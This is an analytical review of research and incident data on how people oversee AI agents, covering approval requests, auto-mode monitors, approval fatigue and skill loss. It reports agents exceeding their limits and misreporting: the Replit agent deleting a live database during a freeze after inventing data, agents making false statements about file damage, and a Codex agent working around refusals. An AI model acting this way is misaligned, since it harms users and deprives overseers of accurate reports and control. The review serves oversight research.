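In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded when 20 people stepped in while working with a web agent, rather than deciding in advance where the errors would be, as researchers usually do. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, for a total of 400 runs. The agent highlighted each action before taking it. The user could let it proceed, pause it, or take over the browser and hand control back later.

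People did only a small part of the work, carrying out an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps on the set tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. They stepped in to correct an error, free an agent stuck in a loop, handle parts of a website that it could not operate, or steer it towards what they wanted.

Some participants did not realise that they had left something out of their request until they saw the agent act. A person who had asked for toothpaste, for example, might think of the brand only when the agent was about to choose one. Similarly, the finance officer knows that the British branch reports in pounds but did not think to say so. He might notice the omission if his agent showed him the five files side by side before combining them.

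Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often, how much and when they stepped in, and by how often they let the agent continue afterwards. They found four styles:

- **Hands-off** users left the agent to work almost entirely by itself.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and took turns with the agent.
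- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively, somewhat earlier, and consistently handed control back.

Only the hands-on and collaborative styles come close to intervening repeatedly at individual steps, so a company's staff will not necessarily intervene just because they can. The study did not measure which style caught the most errors. Participants could also try a task up to three times and choose which run to submit, so the runs may not be typical of how people work with an agent.

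The researchers then trained two models to predict when a person would step in, so that an agent could ask for help at those moments and otherwise leave its user alone. On new runs, each model identified only about a fifth of the steps at which people had intervened, and about half of the interventions it predicted were correct. The better model classified about 85 percent of all steps correctly, but a rule that always predicted no intervention did equally well because interventions are rare.

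Sixteen people who tried an agent with such a model still rated it, on average, 36.8 percent higher than the original participants had rated the earlier version. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions. The ratings also measure how useful people found the agent, not whether they caught its mistakes.

A model that predicts interventions from past behaviour learns where people did step in, which is not always where they should have. If officers regularly fail to notice unconverted currencies, the records will contain no interventions at those steps, and the model will learn not to prompt the user at them. Users would then have less to do but no better protection against the errors they tend to miss.

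### Restarting a run from an earlier step

A user who notices a problem only at the end of a run is too late to intervene during it. Some users of Magentic-UI had wanted to return to the faulty step. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a system for coding agents that makes this possible. VibeTrace draws each run as a diagram of connected steps. The user can pick any earlier step, write a correction, and have the agent continue along a new branch. The agent keeps the work done before that point, and the old branch stays visible for comparison.

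Suppose the finance officer reads the finished memo and wonders why the British bar is so short. He could follow the diagram back to step 4, tell the agent that the British amounts are in pounds, and let it redo the later steps. He would be combining a review of finished work with intervention at a step, without having needed to be present when the agent first reached step 4. If the memo had already gone out, however, creating a new branch would not recall it.

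VibeTrace's developers first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, most of whom checked a run after it had finished. If they let a faulty run continue, the error could spread, and if they started again, they lost the good work too. One VibeTrace user, who was building a web app that suggests meals, avoided both problems. The agent had chosen a visual style without consulting him, so he returned to the point just before it started building, kept the earlier discussion of features, and told it to settle the design first. The agent then asked him several design questions, and he preferred the result.

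This is a single example, and no experiment has compared restarting runs this way with starting again or correcting the agent as it works. The controlled test of VibeTrace examined how people read runs. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with the diagram and five with an ordinary log. They got 95 percent right with the diagram, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76 percent and 99.7 seconds with the log.

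Someone who is asked a question about a run also knows there is something to find, unlike someone reading the officer's memo. The diagram marks failed actions in red, but the script at step 4 ran without failing, so it would look like any other step. Yan and colleagues did test whether an agent can learn from corrections, and it solved slightly more programming problems afterwards. But an automatic checker replaced the user in that test, so nobody had to notice a mistake.

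### Information and awareness

An ordinary approval request requires a decision but gives the person almost no information about the run. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until such a request appears. The request with a log or a summary did give people information they would otherwise have lacked, but that information came from the display rather than from clicking "approve", and a reviewer could read the same display after the run. The request adds the chance to refuse before the file leaves the company.

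Editing a plan let people change it but did not show them how the agent would carry out what they wrote. In the currency task, participants could not see that one transaction would be lost if a step contained two. Live monitoring showed people a lot, but mostly about the agent's path. Seeing a proposed action while they could still change it was more useful when it reminded them of a preference they had not stated or showed a choice they could compare with the request, as in the trip to Japan.

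Unlike the other forms, restarting from an earlier step could let the user compare two versions of the run and see what his correction changed. Bainbridge thought operators learn about a plant in much this way, but this has not been tested with users of agents.

None of these six studies measured situation awareness directly, by stopping a run and questioning people about it. The comprehension scores of Hossain and colleagues come closest, though they concern single decisions in separate scenarios. The VibeTrace questions tested how well people could read a finished record, and Tang and colleagues asked whether people had noticed any manipulation. The other three studies relied on people's choices and ratings such as trust, control or usefulness. The air traffic controllers' ratings of their own awareness showed that such ratings are a poor substitute for direct measurement.

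A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could have one group of officers approve every step of the branch comparison and a second group correct some steps or do them themselves. They could stop the comparison at step 20, open the trace for a third group that had not yet seen it, and ask all three groups which currency the British figures are in.

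## Usage logs, interviews and incident reports

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment answered 12 approval requests each, and those in Yan's answered at most 18. A programmer who works with an agent every day may answer thousands, about their own files and often with a deadline. AI companies' usage logs, interviews and surveys, and public reports of damage give some idea of what such people do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development, where, unlike in the finance officer's memo, many mistakes show up as soon as somebody runs the code.

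### How often people approve

Step approval is common in commercial agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 of the 21 products they examined in April 2026. They say a single instruction to reorganise the login code can trigger dozens of approval requests.

The fullest logs come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the more cautious users may have moved to other settings.

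Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything. If the finance officer had set such a rule for Python, the script at step 4 would have run without the officer seeing it. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests switched off.

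### Inattention or justified trust

Anthropic suspects that many of the users behind the 97 percent approval rate click without looking, but this can't be inferred from the rate alone. If one request in a thousand deserved a refusal, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer decides whether the company's agent Codex may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work without asking. On a sample of OpenAI's own work from March 2026, this reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests, a high rate that fatigue can't explain.

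A user can also reasonably skip reading approval requests if the agent proposes harmful actions so rarely that reading the requests isn't worth the effort.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3 percent of its permission requests. The rates would differ even if people read both with equal care, because a plan contains choices about what the user wants and most commands don't. Users may also reject a sound plan just because they have thought of something to add.

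A company can't tell from a count of approvals whether people are inattentive or have good reason to trust the agent. To find out, it would need to know whether people refuse the requests they should, whether they look longer at risky requests than at routine ones, and how much damage results from the requests they approve.

To test refusals directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

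That decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in these records, but it has weaknesses. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. None of them were working on their own files, so they had little to lose, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces manual approval.

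Most of these testers were plainly not checking the requests. But the test doesn't show whether ordinary users are wrong to trust their agents, because that depends on how often a real agent proposes something dangerous. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who answers 100 requests a day and misses 86 percent of the dangerous ones would approve one about every 116 working days. That rate might be acceptable for a student's exercise but ruinous for a company's customer database.

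### Interruptions

People who stop approving steps may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

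Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is the best sign in the logs that people can stop approving each step and still oversee the agent.

Part of the increase may arise simply because users who have switched off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to correct it, whereas users who still get requests can refuse them. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. About 91 percent of their turns still ran without an interruption, and the logs do not show whether anyone was watching those turns.

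In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, as the finance officer would if he pointed out the pounds. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. An AI model sorted these cases, and Anthropic's privacy rules kept its staff from reading the conversations to check the model's sorting.

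Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). But an agent asks only about uncertainty it detects, and the officer's agent did not detect that there was a decision to make about currencies.

People's ability to correct a failing run seems to depend on how well they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, experts on the task reached a verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone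 else.

This fits the argument that people need knowledge to intervene in an agent's individual steps. But the evidence is partly circular, because a model rated each person's expertise from the same conversation, based partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

### The automatic check that replaced approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative to manual approval on 24 March. On 14 August, the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder run without a check. A second AI model reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent tries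 another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approval requests to the user resume.

In one of the cases behind the design, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. An ordinary approval request would have helped only if the user had recognised the name.

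The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers, though the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the other 11 percent would have gone through. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. The company conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

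Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

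A check for dangerous actions may not keep an agent within what its user authorised. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) collected 50 work sessions from six developers and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode stopped six of them when the sessions were replayed through it. In one session, it allowed an agent working in one project to delete a folder in another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode was not built to detect such cases. They were also testing a rival design and used their own definition of a boundary, and many of the 291 actions may have been harmless.

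Auto mode would also let the mistake at step 4 through, since combining five files in a project folder endangers nothing. Manual approval at least showed the officer the script, but judging by the testers, he would probably have approved it anyway, so he may not lose much with auto mode. OpenAI reports that Codex with its automatic reviewer stops for a person about 200 times less often than it does with manual approval.

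### What developers say they do

Usage logs record what users click but not why. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that live monitoring was rare and that most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. They broke large jobs into small ones beforehand, so each run was short, and then checked the result.

The developers had little faith in correcting a run midway. One said that giving the right context to an agent that had gone wrong did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. These agents were from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to correction. But the complaint suggests one reason people might not intervene at individual steps even when they can.

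Reviewing at the end was also hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. The developers also had to reread everything after each fix in case the agent had changed something else.

Most of the 17 interviewees relied on shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were the kind of error that passing tests conceal. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces.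 Twelve of the interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers.

*Let the Agent Do It?* covers a broader group, with interviews of 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6 percent said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

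In the interviews, fatigue and impatience were hard to tell apart. One practitioner found reading every request exhausting. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose, which was to work faster. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. The researchers conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants. That conclusion matters for any agent that learns its permissions from past clicks.

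More respondents said they interrupted or redirected the agent (69.2 percent) than said they checked changes step by step (30.8 percent). This roughly matches Anthropic's description of experienced users, although the survey did not measure how often respondents did either.

Refusing an agent's requests can achieve little. In an interview, one developer described refusing several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working. It had apparently found another approach, and the developer could not tell whether this approach complied with the refusals.

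The practitioners volunteered and reported their own conduct, which people tend to remember favorably. Before testing their design in May 2026, Li and colleagues asked 16 users of AI agents how they handled requests. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button to make them go away. Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn cannot give a reliable percentage. But together with the planted commands, their answers suggest that 47.7 percent overestimates how many people actually read the requests.

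### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described harm that had occurred, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused known harm.

Zhong and colleagues assigned each report one or more causes. The model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218. The user's review contributed to 105, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 in which the approval request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A request to run the officer's script at step 4 would be equally uninformative if it gave only the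 file name.

We can't conclude that manual approval would have prevented the 80 cases, because nobody knows how those users would have responded to the requests. Automatic approval may also be no more common in the reports than in everyday use. The 80 cases are 28 percent of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off, though these figures cover different products and periods and can't be compared closely.

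People reported noticing the harm at once in 83 percent of the cases where this was known. The true share is probably lower, since people can only report damage they have noticed. Where the agents' reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases and made false statements about the harm in 11 percent. Forty percent of the cases with a known outcome involved losses that nobody could fully reverse.

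In 28 reports, the agent had lost one of the user's instructions because the software shortened its record of a long session to make room. A user who writes "never delete anything" at the start of a run may reasonably think the instruction still applies at step 200, and the screen may not show that it has been lost.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. With YoloFS, reviewing at the end can prevent damage as well as discover it, if the user spots the problem among all the other changes. The file system cannot take back a password that the agent has already sent to someone.

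### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community called SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. He posted publicly about the project as he worked. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

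| Point in the run | What Lemkin could see | What he could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | The app, and messages from an agent that had already invented data and reported false results | Tell the agent in writing to change nothing without permission. He had no setting that would enforce this |
| At the deletion | No request for his approval | Nothing, because the command ran without him |
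| Afterwards | Missing data, and the agent's admission that it had acted without permission | Question the agent about what had happened |
| During recovery | The agent's statement that restoring the data was impossible | Try the restore function anyway, which worked |

Lemkin had found earlier errors and forbidden further changes, but this freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, which later broke it. Wang, Li and Tian trace the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to the live data during development work. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases.

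Step approval would probably have helped here. The agent later wrote that it had run a routine command to update a database's structure, which many users would have approved without thinking during normal work. During a freeze, though, any request to change the database would have been alarming, however it was worded. The officer has no such simple rule, because he wants his agent to combine the files.

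The account is limited as evidence because it rests mainly on Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages. The agent was wrong about the restore function, so its explanation of its actions may also be wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a crash in which the person supervising the automation had working controls. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

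The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path correctly. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety operator behind the wheel could have seen the road ahead and braked or steered at any time, but she had been looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

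The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked how operators had behaved on past drives, although they were able to.

An approval request would have let Lemkin block the critical command, which he had no control over even though he was paying attention. But the planted-command test suggests that many users who receive such requests are like the operator, who had a brake pedal but was not looking.

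The investigators could reconstruct the operator's glances because the car had recorded its own data and a video of her. A company that makes agents could record similar data, such as how long a request stayed open and whether the user looked at the details. These records would help settle the dispute over the 97 percent.

### How many steps one person can follow

Even a careful user has limited time to check an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each instruction sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. That makes roughly 40 actions per session, as many as in the branch comparison. People using Hossain and colleagues' summaries needed 33 seconds per decision, and at that rate checking 40 actions would take about 22 minutes.

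Some runs are far longer. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. If the agent took one step every ten seconds, a person reading all 2,520 steps at 33 seconds each would need about 23 hours. An engineer at the software company Gusto had started 2,425 sessions since December. If those were typical sessions, reading every action in them would take more than 100 eight-hour days.

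Several agents at once make the arithmetic worse. If each of $n$ agents takes a step every $s$ seconds, and a person needs $t$ seconds to check a step, the share of steps that person can follow is at most

$$f = \frac{s}{n\,t}$$

If each agent takes a step every ten seconds and each check takes 33 seconds, an officer could check about 30 percent of one agent's steps, 6 percent of the steps of five agents, or 1.5 percent of those of 20. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said users cannot really see what these sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are following.

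If the agents wait for approval, the officer can check every step, but together they can go only as fast as he can approve their steps. In eight hours without a break, he could approve about 870 steps, whether they came from one agent or from 20. Once the agents reach that limit, adding another would only lengthen the queue.

He could manage if he checked only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface. At that rate, the overnight run would contain about 20, which he could check in 11 minutes. This is a strong practical argument for keeping step approval for irreversible actions, although an AI model made the estimate and the share will vary with the kind of work. Checking only those actions would not help with step 4, which is reversible.

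METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cited this estimate in February 2026, and newer models may well manage longer tasks. The estimate is in hours of human work, so it doesn't show how long an agent would run or how many steps it would take. Because the model would fail at half of such tasks, somebody has to check each result.

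Suppose reviewing a task takes a tenth of the time needed to do it by hand. A five-hour task then takes half an hour to review. If agents took on tasks ten times as long and this ratio stayed the same, each review would take five hours, as long as doing one of the shorter tasks by hand.

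## Studies of skill loss

The finance officer needs the ability to judge what he reads as well as the time to check it. Bainbridge expected operators to lose this ability over months and years, which an hour-long experiment cannot test. Researchers call it deskilling when people lose an ability through lack of practice, or never acquire it. They have studied it in airline pilots, doctors who search for growths in the bowel, and programmers learning a new tool. None of these people were supervising AI agents, but the results give some idea of which abilities fade and what preserves them.

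### Pilots who leave the thinking to a computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted the pilots' errors.

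Casner and his co-authors expected some skills to last better than others. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and move the controls well, but had become much worse at cognitive tasks, such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was. Casner and his co-authors wanted to know whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly all the time but use a computer for much of the cognitive work.

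In one study of 16 pilots, manual flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off. The pilots had more trouble controlling their speed in the hectic minutes after an abandoned landing.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer, which none of them ever practised. Only one got through the test without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course, and seven were at least two nautical miles off at the point where they had to break off the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which is close to what Bainbridge called working storage. They had not forgotten how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 had no trouble tuning the radio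 beacon.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An officer might likewise remark that the British bar looks short and then keep reading without checking it.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, thinking ahead, or thinking about something unrelated to the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent when it was not. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when all the airspeed readings failed (correlation of 0.76).

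Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they stop paying attention to it. If so, an officer who closely followed his agent's work live could stay in practice without doing any of it. But the researchers tested only 16 pilots, only once, and had no earlier scores to show that anyone had got worse. Pilots whose minds wander may always have been weaker navigators, or may have been paying less attention that day. The researchers also doubt that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

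Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes practised with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they moved the controls by hand but followed the flight director's guidance. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain a pilot's skill at reading the instruments. Their concern also applies to step approval, where an officer who approves a script does even less than these pilots because the agent both chooses the action and carries it out.

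### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who use such a system perform when it is off.

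Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021, and from then on the date determined whether doctors used it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

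This observational study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies as before, and these patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways nobody recorded. Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible causes. The drop was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

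Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI was partly making up for a decline it had caused. If so, trials that compare AI-assisted doctors with the same doctors working unaided would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

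If the decline was real, the doctors may have begun to look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. Three months was probably too short for them to forget how to recognise an adenoma, because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

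Bainbridge, like Mitchell and colleagues, recommends regular manual work to preserve skill, but this may not be enough, since the Polish doctors did plenty of it. An officer who built every second branch comparison himself might still check carelessly if he had come to expect the agent to find the problems.

### What happened when the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

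| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group performed significantly differently afterwards from how it had performed before.

The trial does not rule out some loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

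The two results can also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both studies, and two of the Polish authors have called the Polish work hypothesis-generating. An officer who keeps using his agent is in the same position as the Polish doctors, so it would help him little that his attention might recover if he stopped.

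Other colonoscopy studies tend to support the Norwegian result. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in their unaided work, and the others did not change significantly. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six doctors.

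In all these studies, the doctor still steered the camera, looked at every image and decided what to remove, while the AI only pointed things out. An agent that combines the sales files and writes the memo leaves its user much less to do.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Many people will use agents for work they have never learned to do, so unlike an experienced doctor, they have no existing skill to lose. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn while an AI assistant helps them. The study included 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been programming for at least seven years. They were given two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes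 and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think they probably learned by resolving these errors.

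The differences within the AI group are most relevant to step-by-step oversight. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
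| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix problems | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who kept asking the AI to fix things sent between five and 15 messages, took the longest and learned the least. In a usage log, they would look like the most involved users. An officer who tells his agent "the British figures look wrong, fix them" also intervenes at a step, but he leaves the agent to work out what is wrong.

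The two people with the highest scores accepted the AI's code, much as an approver does, and then made sure they understood it. Approving a step may therefore teach a person something if they study it.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. The randomized comparison between AI and no AI is much stronger evidence, but it covers only about an hour and measures learning rather than the loss of existing skills. The participants also received a flat fee and had no need to use Trio again.

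The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, and it did not act on its own. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people take even less part in the work. They leave testing that prediction to future studies.

### The generation effect

The generation effect, which came up in the meta-analysis of automation experiments, is one possible reason doing a step might teach more than approving it. In a typical experiment, some people read word pairs such as "rapid – fast", while others see "rapid – f" and have to supply the second word. Those who supply the word usually remember it better later. To produce it, they have to search their memory and use the relation between the two words, which people who only read the pair can skip.

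The officer is in the position of the reader when he reads a script that converts pounds into euros. If he instead decides for himself that the British file needs converting, he retrieves what he knows about that branch and connects it with the task. That should make it easier for him to think of currencies the next time, including when he is only checking somebody else's work.

Physical effort doesn't seem to improve learning. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants typed out the AI's code instead of pasting it. They took longer but scored no better on the quiz. Making the officer retype a formula before the agent may use it would slow him down without teaching him much. Asking him what the formula should do before he sees it would be closer to generation.

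Remembering a word for a few minutes is very different from keeping a professional skill for years, so the generation effect supports only a guess here. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because the two programmers who scored 86 percent learned by asking questions about code they had not written.

### What each kind of oversight practises

People mostly get better at what they do, so it helps to compare what the officer would practise on the branch comparison in each case.

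| Activity | What he practises | What he can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the finished work | Judging whether results are plausible and tracing odd ones to their cause | Deciding how to do the comparison |
| Approving a step | Reading a proposal and accepting or refusing it | Thinking of an alternative, or of what is missing |
| Correcting a step | Noticing a fault, explaining it and saying what should happen instead | Every step that looks right to him |
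| Doing a step | Choosing a method, carrying it out and dealing with his own errors | Checking work that somebody else has done |

Approval does the least to maintain an officer's skills, because he can do it without using any of his own knowledge of the branches. Reviewing does more than its reputation suggests. An officer who traces a short bar back to step 4 practises diagnosis, the ability in which Casner and colleagues' pilots were weak and Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind. He doesn't get that practice if he only skims the memo.

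*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, questions whether reviewing is enough. Its example is a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI, and the question is when the lawyer would lose the ability to sense a strategic omission. The article has no data on lawyers, but the example is useful here because the missing conversion at step 4 is also an omission. The officer is more likely to notice it if he sometimes does the step himself.

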